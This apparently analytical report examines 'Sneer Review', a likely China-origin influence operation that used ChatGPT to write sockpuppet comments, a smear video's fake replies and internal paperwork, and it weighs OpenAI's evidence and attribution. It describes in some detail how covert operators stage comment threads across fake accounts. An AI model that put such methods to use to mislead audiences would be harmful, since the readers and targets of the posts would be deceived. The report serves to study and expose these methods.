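# Operation "Sneer Review": a China-origin influence operation that wrote its posts and its performance review with ChatGPT

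## How OpenAI came to report the operation in June 2025

"Sneer Review" is OpenAI's name for a covert influence operation, probably based in China. Its operators used ChatGPT to write hundreds of social media comments, and a network of fake accounts posted many of them. The operators also used ChatGPT for office paperwork, including a performance review of the operation. OpenAI banned their ChatGPT accounts and described the case in a threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published on 5 June 2025. Almost everything publicly known about the operation comes from the report's seven pages on it.

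### What an AI company can see

In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI defined a covert influence operation as an attempt to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it or what they want. The posts need not be false. A comment applauding cuts to foreign aid is ordinary politics when an American voter writes it, but an office abroad that orders dozens of versions and spreads them across fake accounts misleads readers about who is talking and how many people agree.

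Social media companies and outside researchers had been exposing such operations for years, usually starting from the finished posts. OpenAI argued in *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) that it comes in at an earlier stage. By the time operators turn to ChatGPT, they generally have internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, but they have not yet published the text they are working on. Email and internet providers can observe the stage before this, and platforms such as TikTok can observe the stage after. OpenAI has the operators' prompts and ChatGPT's outputs, including drafts that were never published and any other work done through the same account, such as a performance review, that TikTok would have no occasion to see.

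This view can connect activities that look separate from outside. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed websites run by an Iranian operation it called STORM-2035. OpenAI then looked for the same people among its own users and found that they were also writing posts for X and Instagram. It told other companies, and Meta, which owns Instagram, confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland. Nobody had publicly linked that campaign to STORM-2035 before.

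Investigators link ChatGPT outputs to public posts by searching for the same text online. A match on a distinctive comment is good evidence that the ChatGPT user and the poster are working together. Matches are not always exact, because operators may edit the text first. In an Iranian case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), the operator seems to have reworded articles before publishing them. The investigators used OpenAI's models to compare the meaning of the ChatGPT output and the published text, and concluded that the published text was very likely a rewrite.

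Private messages are even harder to trace. In another case in the June 2025 report, OpenAI saw users translate what looked like direct messages and polish a letter to a US senator. Online searches did not turn up the messages, and the letter may or may not have been sent.

OpenAI also sees little of what happens to a post after it is published. It can see the number of likes under a video, as any visitor can, but it lacks the platform's records of which accounts liked or watched it, which would help separate real viewers from fake or purchased ones. It also cannot see the work that operators do with other companies' models.

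OpenAI may have to infer even which country an operation comes from. It does not allow access to its models from China, and the operators described in its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) got in through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. In its Chinese cases, the company has therefore pointed to other signs, such as prompts in Chinese or activity that matches mainland business hours.

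### Chinese operations known by early 2025

The best-known Chinese operation was Spamouflage, a network of fake accounts that researchers first described publicly in 2019. In August 2023 Meta announced that it had removed thousands of the network's accounts and Pages. *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, by Meta's security chief, Rosen (2023), called Spamouflage the largest known cross-platform operation in the world, active on more than 50 apps, and linked it to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Operation "Spamouflage"* (2024), the FBI attributed some of the network's social media activity to a unit within the Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police.

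The operation was large but attracted few readers. Ben Nimmo, who then led Meta's threat intelligence work, called it the "largest, though unsuccessful, and most prolific" operation Meta knew of, according to the German broadcaster DW. Meta believed the operators had bought many of the accounts from commercial spammers in countries such as Vietnam and Bangladesh.

By 2023 people in the Spamouflage network were using ChatGPT. They used it to debug code for a website that denounced Chinese critics abroad as traitors, and to generate articles accusing Japan of polluting the sea with wastewater from Fukushima. In April 2024 they used it to write English comments attacking Cai Xia, a dissident and former professor at the Communist Party's Central Party School. One X account posted the first comment and a cluster of others replied. OpenAI saw no real accounts join in. The Sneer Review operators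 later used the same method of posting from a main account and replying from others, although OpenAI did not link them to Spamouflage.

The February 2025 report added two cases. One, which OpenAI called "Peer Review", mostly involved surveillance. The users behind it wrote what looked like sales pitches for a tool called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", which would collect posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms and pick out calls to attend protests about human rights in China. They claimed in the pitches that the tool's reports had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the West. OpenAI could not verify any of this. The code its investigators saw mostly relied on a version of Llama, a Meta model that anyone can download and run, so OpenAI had no way to know whether the tool was in use.

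One account in the same cluster also drafted an apparent end-of-year performance review, in which the author claimed to have produced phishing emails for clients in China. OpenAI had therefore seen someone write up their own covert work in at least one Chinese case before Sneer Review.

The other February case, "Sponsored Discontent", involved public posts. Its operators wrote short comments against Cai Xia, which X accounts posing as Americans or Indians then posted to little effect. They also had ChatGPT translate Chinese articles and expand them into long Spanish ones about American problems such as homelessness, drug use and political violence. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador ran these, often on the day the operators generated them. The operators had probably paid for some of the space, since at least one article carried a "sponsored" label and they had asked ChatGPT to translate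 references to receipts from a Latin American news organization. OpenAI said it had not previously seen a likely Chinese operation place articles in mainstream Latin American outlets.

### The report of 5 June 2025

The June report covered ten cases from the three months since February. OpenAI judged that four of them, including Sneer Review, probably originated in China. In "VAGue Focus", operators posed as journalists and consultants to get information from people in the United States and Europe. "Uncle Spam" argued both sides of American debates, such as the one over tariffs. In the fourth case, users connected to two known hacking groups, Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda, sought help with scripts and technical research. The other six cases included a job scam run from Cambodia and a Philippine marketing firm mass-producing praise for President Marcos.

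Most of the cases have the same layout, adapted from a framework by the research company Graphika that splits an operation into actor, behavior and content. OpenAI replaced "content" with "completions", the term for what a model writes in answer to a prompt, and added a section on impact. The "actor" section gives OpenAI's view of who was behind the accounts, and the "behavior" section describes how they used ChatGPT and where the results appeared.

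The headings do not sort the evidence by strength. Under "actor" in the Sneer Review case, for example, OpenAI put both its own observation that the users mostly wrote prompts in Chinese and one user's unverified statement about their employer.

OpenAI said little about how it found the operation. It detected accounts generating social media posts in bulk, in a way consistent with a covert influence operation, and noticed the internal documents while investigating. It credited a lead from Meta for Uncle Spam but mentioned no tip for Sneer Review. It did not say how many ChatGPT accounts it banned or when they were active.

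OpenAI named the operation after the activity it considered most distinctive, an attack on *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. The operators generated dozens of hostile comments about the game and then an article claiming that it had faced a widespread backlash. The "review" in the name is easy to misread as the performance review, which has drawn most of the later interest.

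Press coverage relied heavily on OpenAI. *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (Bond, 2025), an article for the American broadcaster NPR, drew on the report and on a press call with Nimmo, who had by then joined OpenAI as a principal investigator. Nimmo said that OpenAI had generally disrupted the ten operations before they reached large audiences, and that "better tools don't necessarily mean better outcomes" for them. The article's photo caption described the four Chinese cases as "likely run by the Chinese government", a stronger claim than OpenAI's, which was only that they probably originated in China.

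In Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, the linguist Emily Bender complained that the NPR article cited only Nimmo and OpenAI's own reports. Bender argued that casting China as the enemy helps the company lobby against regulation at home, and that such stories make it seem normal for an unaccountable business to monitor what people type. The report gives some support to the point about motive, since it opens with OpenAI's policy proposals to the US government and its case for "democratic AI". None of this shows that the case study is wrong. The posts were public, and OpenAI printed screenshots of several, but outsiders cannot check the prompts or the internal documents.

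### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates the reach of most influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020 and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published. Researchers who uncover an operation rarely know what its operators wanted to achieve, and can hardly ever measure whether it changed anyone's mind. *The Breakout Scale* therefore proposes judging operations by what researchers can observe, which is whether the content stays on one platform or moves across several, and whether it stays in one community or spreads through many.

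| Category | What puts an operation there | Examples from OpenAI's reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It spreads in one community on one platform | STORM-2035 (June 2025) |
| 2 | It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform | Spamouflage (2024), Uncle Spam, VAGue Focus |
| 3 | It spreads on several social media platforms and reaches several communities | Sneer Review, at the low end and on a condition |
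| 4 | Mainstream media outside social media amplify it | Sponsored Discontent |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | – |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | – |

OpenAI would lower Sneer Review's rating if most of the likes and views on X and TikTok turned out to be fake. Even with that condition, the rating was the highest OpenAI gave any influence operation in the June report.

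OpenAI's wording of the categories is looser than the Brookings original. It described Category 3 as activity on multiple platforms "with engagement on multiple platforms", whereas the Brookings definition requires the content to reach multiple communities. Ten thousand views do not show that it did, even if all are real, because they could all come from one circle of like-minded users.

The Category 4 rating for Sponsored Discontent has a different weakness. OpenAI based it on the news sites' wide readership, but conceded that it could not establish how many people engaged with the articles. If the operators paid for the space, the rating reflects their budget more than any editor's interest. Unlike a purchased like, though, a paid article may still reach real readers.

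The Breakout Scale is designed to gauge impact "without having to measure changes in behavior" (Brookings, *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*, 2020). *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* accepts it for operations that need to go viral, but finds it of limited use for those that work by building relationships or settling into a community. For VAGue Focus, for example, OpenAI rated only the public posts and said it had too little evidence to assess the private approaches. The scale fits Sneer Review fairly well because that operation staged comment threads on open platforms.

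### The two published versions

OpenAI published the case first in the June 2025 PDF and later as a separate web page, *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025). The shorter web page repeats much of the PDF's wording but leaves out some of the most useful evidence.

One cut concerns a video attacking the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch. In the PDF, OpenAI compared the number of comments the operators had generated for the video with the number shown under the TikTok post. The web page omits both figures but still describes "the majority of comments" as inauthentic. It also omits the like and share counts that OpenAI had taken as a sign of fake engagement on a Facebook copy of a video.

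The web page covers the internal documents in a single sentence. In the PDF, OpenAI described the performance review's contents and added that the network's online behavior closely matched the procedures in it. The web page omits both the contents and the comparison, and the comparison is OpenAI's main reason for taking the document seriously.

The web page's new title drops the word "likely". It reads "China-origin influence activity", where the PDF has "Likely China-origin activity" under the case's name. According to the new subtitle, the accounts criticized "a Taiwanese social media influencer", but the text below it mentions no such person and describes the game, as the PDF does. This is most likely a careless summary.

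The web page's date, 1 June 2025, is also unreliable. It is four days before the date on the landing page for OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the report named on the web page as the source of the reprinted case. OpenAI's page on Spamouflage is dated 1 May 2024, although the original report came out on 30 May, so these dates probably mark only the month. Where the two versions differ, the PDF is more reliable.

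## What the operation posted and how far it spread

The Sneer Review operators mostly wrote short comments in English and Chinese, with a few in Urdu. OpenAI found many of them on TikTok and X, and less material on Reddit, Facebook and various websites. The subjects were a Taiwanese game, a Pakistani activist and the closure of an American aid agency. OpenAI considered all three closely aligned with China's geostrategic interests.

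### How the operators staged a conversation

A typical thread started with a post from a "main" account, which the operators had often apparently created just for that post. Other accounts in the network then replied with comments also written with ChatGPT. Readers would find a discussion already under way and could not easily tell that the same people were behind the post and the replies. The operators' performance review describes much the same routine.

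The operators posted a TikTok video about the US aid agency USAID, titled "Shutting down #USAID is just the #BEGINNING!". They used ChatGPT to generate the channel's name, the subtitles and every comment visible in the screenshot that OpenAI published.

The Philippine marketing firm in the same June report, whose operation OpenAI called "High Five", also built up threads on its own TikTok channels, but on Facebook it commented under news stories from mainstream outlets, where many real readers were already arguing. It generated several hundred comments for one story that drew about 23,000, so most readers probably never saw the firm's comments. The Sneer Review operators, by contrast, could fill a thread with their own comments but still had to get people to look at it.

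The accounts were not very convincing on close inspection. On TikTok, their screen names often didn't match the language of their comments. One account with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and accounts with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English. On X, the commenters typically had cartoon profile pictures, and some had names associated with cryptocurrency.

These signs would prove little about a single account, since many real people use cartoon avatars and some Koreans know Urdu, but a cluster of such accounts under one post is harder to explain innocently. OpenAI's better evidence was the matching text. The mismatched names would make sense if the operators had bought or taken over existing accounts, as Meta believed the Spamouflage operators had done with many of theirs, but OpenAI did not say where these accounts came from.

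The operators put less work into Facebook. They used ChatGPT to make names and profile pictures for two Pages that posed as news outlets, and published only a handful of posts on each. They also wrote a few longer pieces in Chinese or English. OpenAI found one of these on Reddit and two on other web forums.

### The "backlash" against Reversed Front

*Reversed Front* is both a board game and a video game. ESC Taiwan developed the mobile version, *Reversed Front: Bonfire*. Players can lead Taiwanese, Hong Kong, Tibetan or Uyghur rebels against the communist government, or play on the government's side, according to MarketBeat's *Hong Kong police accuse a mobile game app of promoting armed revolution*.

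The operators generated dozens of comments in Chinese criticizing the game, and then an article about a widespread backlash against it. The article, which appeared on an online forum, described hostility that the operators had at least partly made up themselves. Some real players may well have disliked the game too. OpenAI did not say whether it had looked for genuine criticism, how many of the comments the operators had posted, or whether the article quoted any of them.

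OpenAI published no figures for likes, views or replies tied to this campaign, the activity it found most distinctive, so there is no public measure of its audience.

On OpenAI's press call, Ben Nimmo said the Chinese operations had targeted many countries and topics, "even including a strategy game", as Bond reported. On 10 June 2025, five days after OpenAI published its report, Hong Kong's national security police warned the public not to download the game, *Bonfire*. In *Police remind public not to download or provide funding to mobile application*, the Hong Kong Police Force accused the developer of using the game as cover for promoting Taiwanese and Hong Kong independence and armed revolution.

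The police warned that anyone who shared or recommended the app might be committing incitement to secession or subversion. Having it on a phone could count as possessing a seditious publication, and in-app purchases could be a crime if the buyer meant to fund secession or subversion. The police also took "disabling action" against electronic messages related to the game, and internet providers had to comply. According to Bloomberg Law's *Hong Kong Bans Video Game in Further National Security Push* (2025), this was the first time Hong Kong had used its national security laws to ban a video game.

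The app was gone from Hong Kong's App Store by the next morning. Chan and Leung (2025) reported in *Hong Kong police inadvertently promote a Taiwanese online game with a warning* that Google searches for it had meanwhile risen by 1,000 percent.

No public evidence connects Sneer Review to the ban. The police based their warning on the app's content and did not mention any public backlash. Both the police and a pro-Beijing comment operation had obvious reasons to target a game about overthrowing the Communist Party, so they would not have needed to coordinate.

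### The smear against Mahrang Baloch

Mahrang Baloch, a doctor, leads the Baloch Yakjehti Committee, a civil rights movement in Balochistan, in southwestern Pakistan. The movement campaigns against enforced disappearances, in which people vanish after the security forces allegedly take them. Her father allegedly disappeared this way in 2009, and his body turned up in 2011, according to *Balochistan activist's life sentence raises fear of unrest* (Janjua, 2026).

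Balochistan is Pakistan's largest and poorest province, although it is rich in gold, copper and other minerals. It matters to China because of the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor, a multibillion-dollar project linked to the Belt and Road Initiative, Beijing's program of infrastructure investment abroad. Armed separatists who want independence or a larger share of the province's resources regularly attack the project. Baloch, whose associates describe her activism as peaceful, has also publicly criticized Chinese investment in the province.

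A TikTok account and a Facebook Page linked to the operation posted a video with a false sexual accusation against her. The operators then had ChatGPT write comments for it in English and Urdu, Pakistan's national language. In the examples OpenAI published, the supposed viewers expressed shock. Comments like these can make a video look popular, and they can also show viewers who are unsure about the accusation that other people apparently believe it.

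OpenAI did not date the video, so it is unclear whether the operators posted it before or after Baloch's arrest in Quetta on 22 March 2025, during a period of protests over disappearances. The authorities later charged her in more than two dozen anti-terrorism cases across Pakistan, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2026).

On 22 June 2026 an anti-terrorism court in Quetta convicted Baloch and Sibghatullah Shahji, another leader of the movement, of murder and terrorism offenses over the death of a paramilitary soldier. Protesters had killed the soldier in the port city of Gwadar in July 2024. Baloch received two life terms, according to Dawn's *Mahrang, another BYC leader sentenced to life in prison* (2026).

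According to *Pakistani rights activist Mahrang Baloch sentenced to life in prison* (Ahmed and Sayeed, 2026), the court found that Baloch had incited the crowd and said eyewitness and medical evidence supported the case. Prosecutors did not accuse her of killing the soldier herself. Balochistan officials called the trial fair.

Human rights bodies disagreed. Amnesty International said the trial was held in secret inside a prison and that prosecutors presented no direct evidence linking either defendant to the violence. UN experts (2026) called the punishment "a travesty of justice" and said the court had inferred an intent to murder from mere participation in a protest. They also noted that the protesters' grievances included the unlawful taking of local land and resources linked to foreign investment.

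Baloch's lawyer, Israr Jattak, said he would challenge the verdict in the Balochistan High Court. She was still in custody in October 2026. Butt (2026) reported in *SHC rejects state appeal challenging Mahrang's acquittal in terrorism, sedition case* that the Sindh High Court rejected the state's appeal against her acquittal in a separate incitement case in Karachi on 19 October. That ruling did not affect the life sentences, and Butt did not mention any decision on an appeal against them. Pakistan's Supreme Court had scheduled a hearing for 21 October on her request for bail in a terrorism case, according to The Express Tribune's *SC to hear Mahrang's bail plea on Oct 21* (2026).

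There is no evidence that the operation contributed to her arrest or conviction. The murder case concerned a 2024 protest. The video played no part in the court's reasoning, as Ahmed and Sayeed reported it, or in the objections from Amnesty and the UN experts. The Pakistani authorities had their own long-running conflict with Baloch's movement.

### Both sides of the USAID closure

The third campaign was about the closure of the US Agency for International Development, or USAID, which had managed much of the American government's foreign aid. On TikTok and X, the operators posted some comments praising the closure and others criticizing it.

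Some of the comments supporting the closure argued that US tariffs had caused economic hardship, so the United States had to cut its spending on aid. An American who wants the government to look after its own people first might make this argument, but it assumes that the tariffs are hurting Americans. China was a major target of those tariffs, so the operators may have cared more about that assumption than about the aid agency.

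This is only a guess, and it does not explain why the operators also criticized the closure. They may have wanted to deepen an American argument regardless of which side benefited, or to include some disagreement so their threads looked like real debates. OpenAI did not say which it thought more likely, or how many comments the operators wrote for each side, which would help show whether they had a preference.

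### What 220 comments and 25,000 likes can show

OpenAI saw the operators generate 220 comments for the Baloch video, while TikTok displayed 199 comments under it. OpenAI took this as a sign that AI had generated most of the visible engagement.

This is probably right about the comments, but the two totals do not prove it. At least 21 of the generated comments were not among the 199 on display. The operators may never have posted them, or TikTok may have removed them. The operators could also, in principle, have posted only a few of the other generated comments, and real viewers could have written the rest of the 199.

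A majority would mean that at least 100 of the 199 comments came from the operators. OpenAI could check this by comparing each displayed comment with the text ChatGPT had produced. It found generated comments under the video and published a screenshot of some, but did not say how many of the 199 matched.

The main reason to think most of the comments were fake is that the operators wrote this batch to simulate a crowd and routinely posted such comments under their own content. If they posted nearly the whole batch and a few comments got lost, the total would be close to 199. They could also have written some comments by hand or with another company's model, in which case the fake share would be higher than a comparison with ChatGPT's outputs would show.

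OpenAI's case study first said the numbers suggested that a majority of the comments on one video were inauthentic, but its closing assessment treated "the majority of comments" as inauthentic without qualification. OpenAI gave this kind of count for no other video.

Two TikTok videos had a combined 25,000 likes, but OpenAI did not give separate totals, so nearly all the likes could belong to one of them. It also did not say which two videos these were, though they were presumably the USAID and Baloch videos, the only ones it described.

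If most of the comments on the Baloch video were fake, fewer than 100 came from real viewers. The video could still have received thousands of real likes, because liking a video takes much less effort than writing a comment. But the network's one Facebook video with published figures also looks suspicious. It had over 1,000 likes but only 21 shares and no comments, and the operation's Pages had no followers who might have seen it. OpenAI thought these figures pointed to inauthentic engagement. Operators willing to buy or fake likes on Facebook would have had little reason not to do the same on TikTok, although OpenAI did not report evidence of a purchase on either platform.

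Tweets from the operation's main account on X typically got around 10,000 views each. OpenAI did not say how many tweets there were, so the total views are unknown. A view means only that a tweet appeared on a screen, not that anyone read it or agreed with it.

The operation met the most resistance on Reddit. One post received 44 upvotes, but two others were blocked or removed. A screenshot shows that Reddit's own filters caught one of the two.

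### A rating that depends on the likes being real

OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 3 on the Breakout Scale. It assumed that the likes and views were real, and would lower the rating only if more evidence emerged that most were fake. Starting at Category 2 and waiting for evidence that they were real would be at least as reasonable, because OpenAI had already concluded that most of the comments were fake and did not identify any real person who had joined a thread or shared the content. Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI described Category 2 as activity on several platforms with little evidence that real people picked up or widely shared the content.

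OpenAI gave the same rating to High Five, whose figures were in some ways more impressive. The Philippine operation's five TikTok channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each, and at least one of its videos had more than a million views. OpenAI warned, much as it did for Sneer Review, that these numbers might not be trustworthy because so many of the comments were inauthentic. It also reported that none of the High Five comments it found had received more than single-digit likes, replies or shares, and that most had received none. It did not publish this information for Sneer Review. Even so, the two ratings probably differ more because of how OpenAI handled doubtful numbers than because one operation reached more people.

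OpenAI thought Sneer Review was still at an early stage when it banned the operators' ChatGPT accounts, so the figures may be a poor guide to what they could have achieved with more time. The ban only removed their access to ChatGPT. OpenAI did not say whether TikTok, X or the other platforms had removed the accounts that posted the comments.

The Breakout Scale also does not measure the harm that a false sexual accusation, like the one against Baloch, can do within a small audience if it includes people who know or threaten the target. UN experts described Balochistan as a deeply patriarchal setting in which women who lead protests face gendered threats. OpenAI did not report any evidence that the video had harmed Baloch, and counts of likes and views would not reveal such harm.

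## What the internal documents show about who ran it and how

The operators' own paperwork is the closest thing to an inside account of Sneer Review. OpenAI's one-paragraph summary of it covers two documents, and OpenAI did not publish the text of either.

One internal document was a performance review that described the steps the operators took to set up and run the operation. It included timelines, the platforms they targeted and the tasks needed to maintain the accounts, starting with instructions to log in to each account and check its activity.

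The other was a detailed essay on how members of China's public security organs, or police system, should cultivate self-discipline and embody Chinese leader Xi Jinping's teachings on the rule of law. It had the style of an official police document. OpenAI's description does not connect the essay's subject to social media.

OpenAI was vague about how many documents there were. Early in the case study it mentioned "internal performance reviews", but it described only one. There may have been others, or the plural may loosely have included the essay. OpenAI said only that the texts "appear to have been" internal documents. It saw the operators draft them in ChatGPT but could not see whether anyone submitted them. According to Bond, the operators wrote the reviews "for their bosses". That is a natural reading, and Bond may have heard it on OpenAI's press call, but the written report does not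 identify a reader.

### What the performance review supports

OpenAI's description of the "performance review" sounds more like a project report combined with a manual than an appraisal of one employee. The author probably expected colleagues or successors to follow the instructions, since people rarely need a written reminder to log in to an account. The timelines suggest that someone planned the work in stages, and the document as a whole suggests that someone else was going to assess the work.

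OpenAI found that the network's behavior on social media "closely mirrored" the procedures in the performance review, which is the best reason to believe the document. Without that match, it could have been a proposal for an operation that never happened. The match shows that the author knew how the operation worked, but it does not show who ordered it. OpenAI could check only the procedures that leave a public trace, such as posting from a main account and replying from others. It could not check whether someone logged in to TikTok every morning. It also did not say which procedures it compared or whether any failed to match.

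A further problem is that ChatGPT may have supplied some of the details in a document it helped write. A user can type in a few notes and get back a page of plausible office procedure, and a model can easily fill in a checklist for maintaining accounts by itself. OpenAI has the prompts, so it could tell which details came from the user, but it did not say.

OpenAI did not disclose how many people worked on the operation, what it cost, who gave the orders or what targets the staff had to meet. It also did not name any unit, give the dates in the timelines or say whether the performance review claimed any results.

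### How other Chinese offices assigned and recorded such work

Two earlier sets of records contain some of the details missing here. The first is two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in the city of Ganzhou, in southeastern China. An anonymous blogger released them in December 2014. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, searched the emails for posts by the "50c party", a nickname for people who post on the government's behalf while posing as ordinary citizens, supposedly for 50 Chinese cents a comment.

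The researchers extracted 43,757 such posts from the emails. Workers sent in copies to claim credit for completed assignments, and the propaganda office then reported to other offices. More than 200 government agencies contributed 99.3 percent of the posts. The propaganda office wrote about a fifth, and others came from agencies with little connection to propaganda, such as the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court.

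King and colleagues found no evidence that anyone received 50 cents a post, or any extra pay. They guessed that posting was part of these employees' existing jobs or "at least rewarded in performance reviews". The Sneer Review document would fit that guess, although it seems to have described a whole operation rather than one employee's output.

The emails also show how quickly the office could work. After the 2013 riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the district sent an email at 5:30 p.m. that highlighted three popular posts about Xinjiang and called the events terrorism. By 8 p.m. it was reporting to the city that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues think the aim was to distract people from the riots.

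Thousands of emails were not enough to establish whether the instructions originated in Zhanggong or higher up. The performance review drafted for Sneer Review might not show the chain of command either, even if OpenAI published all of it.

The Zhanggong posts were mostly patriotic praise for readers in China, and almost none argued with anyone or taunted foreign countries. The second set of records describes work much more like Sneer Review's. In April 2023, U.S. prosecutors charged 34 Chinese police officers who allegedly belonged to the Beijing-based "912 Special Project Working Group". The U.S. Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged* accuses the group of using thousands of fake personas to harass critics of the Communist Party abroad and to spread propaganda.

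According to the prosecutors, the headquarters of the Ministry of Public Security chose the topics. A Bloomberg article in Stars and Stripes (2023) describes two of the assignments, or "taskings". In May 2022 the group allegedly received instructions to use the second anniversary of George Floyd's death to draw attention to police brutality and racism in the United States. An earlier assignment, from about August 2021, concerned the theory that COVID-19 had leaked from a Chinese laboratory. If others insisted on pursuing it, the officers were to demand investigations of American laboratories too.

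New members received a step-by-step guide, which the FBI described in an affidavit quoted in SC Media's *DoJ*. They had to change their accounts' profile pictures, install translation tools, and translate and post articles from approved websites. They also had to check for and answer replies every day, so that the accounts would not appear to be "flooding" the site. Some accounts posted material and others quickly amplified it. Four to ten officers worked each shift, around the clock.

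The Justice Department alleged that the group tracked its officers' performance and rewarded those who ran several personas without the platforms or other users detecting them. The department believed all the defendants were in China, where an American court could not easily try them.

The daily checks and coordinated amplification resemble what OpenAI reported about Sneer Review, but this is weak evidence of police involvement. Anyone who runs dozens of fake accounts has to log in and make sure they still work, and the Philippine marketing firm behind High Five staged threads in much the same way. The resemblance makes the Sneer Review document more believable, but it doesn't identify who wrote it.

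### Why staff might overstate their work

People who write about their own work for a superior want it to look good. The rewards in the 912 group, as prosecutors described them, would encourage officers to keep many accounts running unnoticed. An officer could do well under that system without persuading anyone, because an account that nobody reads can go unnoticed for a long time. When Bloomberg checked one Twitter account that prosecutors had linked to the group, it had no followers and almost no engagement.

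The Sneer Review operators had similar opportunities to exaggerate their results. They could have listed Facebook as a target platform even though their Pages there had no followers, and they could have reported fake likes even if those likes fooled no readers. There is no evidence that they did this.

The parts of the review that OpenAI described cover timelines, platforms and routine tasks. These are less tempting to exaggerate than results, and the public posts partly confirm them. The review is therefore fairly good evidence of how the operators worked, but it provides little evidence of how well they did.

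King and colleagues faced the same problem in Zhanggong, where workers might have sent the propaganda office only the posts most likely to please it. To test this, they downloaded everything that 498 accounts named in the emails had posted on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Cheerleading made up about 80 percent of the posts in the emails but only 51 percent of the posts from the accounts. Argumentative praise or criticism was almost absent from the emails but made up 6 percent of the accounts' posts.

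This does not necessarily mean the workers hid anything, since some of the accounts belonged to real people who also posted about their own lives. The researchers concluded that the overall pattern held. OpenAI similarly compared the Sneer Review document with the public posts, but published only its conclusion.

### A country, but no institution

OpenAI attributed Sneer Review to China but was no more specific. The first piece of published evidence is that the prompts were mostly in Chinese. This is weak evidence by itself, because people in Taiwan, Singapore and many other places also write Chinese. For VAGue Focus, OpenAI also cited activity during mainland business hours, but it did not mention working hours for Sneer Review.

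The choice of subjects is more persuasive. Mahrang Baloch has enemies in Pakistan, but they would have little reason to attack a Taiwanese game. The comments on USAID took both sides, so they don't indicate who was responsible. The police essay is further evidence of a Chinese origin, because few people outside China would need to write about how officers should follow Xi's teachings. A Chinese origin is very likely, even without any technical evidence OpenAI may not have published.

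The evidence about institutions is much weaker. One user stated in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, the Communist Party body that directs media and public messaging. OpenAI said it had no independent evidence for this. Users often tell a chatbot that they hold a position to get an answer in the right style, so the statement could be true, roughly true or invented. Even if true, it would not identify a specific department, because the party has propaganda departments at several levels. The Zhanggong office, for example, was part of one that served a single district.

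The essay points to the police, a separate bureaucracy. A text on police self-discipline is of little use except to someone who has to submit, publish or deliver it, so it is harder to see why anyone would invent a need for it. The essay is therefore decent evidence that one of the users had some business with the police, but it doesn't show whether that business included the social media comments.

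OpenAI did not say whether the same person wrote the review, wrote the essay and claimed to work for the Propaganda Department.

It is equally plausible that a police unit or a propaganda office ran the operation. If it was a police unit, the essay would be ordinary office work, the 912 case would be a precedent, and the user who mentioned the Propaganda Department would have been lying or imprecise. If it was a propaganda office, the user told the truth, and the essay may have come from a police employee assigned to help with the comments. Zhanggong's propaganda office, for example, drew on staff from across the local government.

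The two bureaucracies may also cooperate. US prosecutors announced charges against two officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China, an internet regulator with some propaganda functions, on the same day as the 912 charges. In CyberScoop's *US charges Chinese government officials in broad scheme to suppress dissent abroad*, the China specialist Dakota Cary expressed surprise that the regulator had apparently been passing "either tasking or information" to the police.

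The simplest explanation for the mixed signals would be that a private contractor ran the operation, because one company can write for both police and propaganda clients. Chinese agencies seem to outsource covert work. In an indictment concerning the hacking company i-Soon, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that the Ministry of Public Security used an extensive network of private companies to break into computers. OpenAI later accused a Chinese technology company of using ChatGPT for a separate influence campaign, according to FOX 5 New York's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* (2026).

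OpenAI did not report any sales pitches or commercial work from the Sneer Review accounts. It found both in the High Five operation, which it linked to the marketing company Comm&Sense Inc. OpenAI rated High Five's reach lower than Sneer Review's, in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale, but could say much more about who was responsible.

The essay may also have been unrelated to the operation. An employee could have used a work account to write it for a second job or for a relative in the police. If so, the main evidence of a police connection would be gone, but the person's employer would still be unknown.

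The published evidence does not establish whether a police unit, a propaganda office or a contractor working for either ran the operation. The contractor explanation is the neatest, but no direct evidence supports it. OpenAI could narrow the possibilities by saying whether one account produced both documents, and whether its user was the one who mentioned the Propaganda Department.

### China's response

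China's foreign ministry did not immediately answer a request for comment on OpenAI's findings, according to Reuters' *OpenAI uncovers more Chinese groups abusing ChatGPT for malicious use* (2025). Liu Pengyu, spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, called cyberspace "difficult to trace" and asked for "sufficient evidence rather than groundless speculation and accusations", according to *OpenAI Says Significant Number of Recent ChatGPT Misuses Likely Came From China* (Orru, 2025). In the remarks Orru reported, Liu did not mention Sneer Review, the internal documents or the Propaganda Department.

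Beijing had been more direct about the 912 charges in 2023, when a foreign ministry spokesman, Wang Wenbin, accused the United States of manipulating the facts. In response to an early version of the Zhanggong study, however, a state-owned newspaper ran an editorial that King and colleagues read as a rare admission that the 50c party existed.

Liu's demand for evidence has some force against the unpublished internal documents, but less against OpenAI's cautious conclusion about the country of origin.

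## Internal reports found in later operations, February to October 2026

OpenAI has not published any link between Sneer Review and the later operations in which it found similar internal documents. The later cases are useful comparisons because they show who else uses ChatGPT for reports on covert work and how much of such a report an investigator can check.

### The police user's status reports

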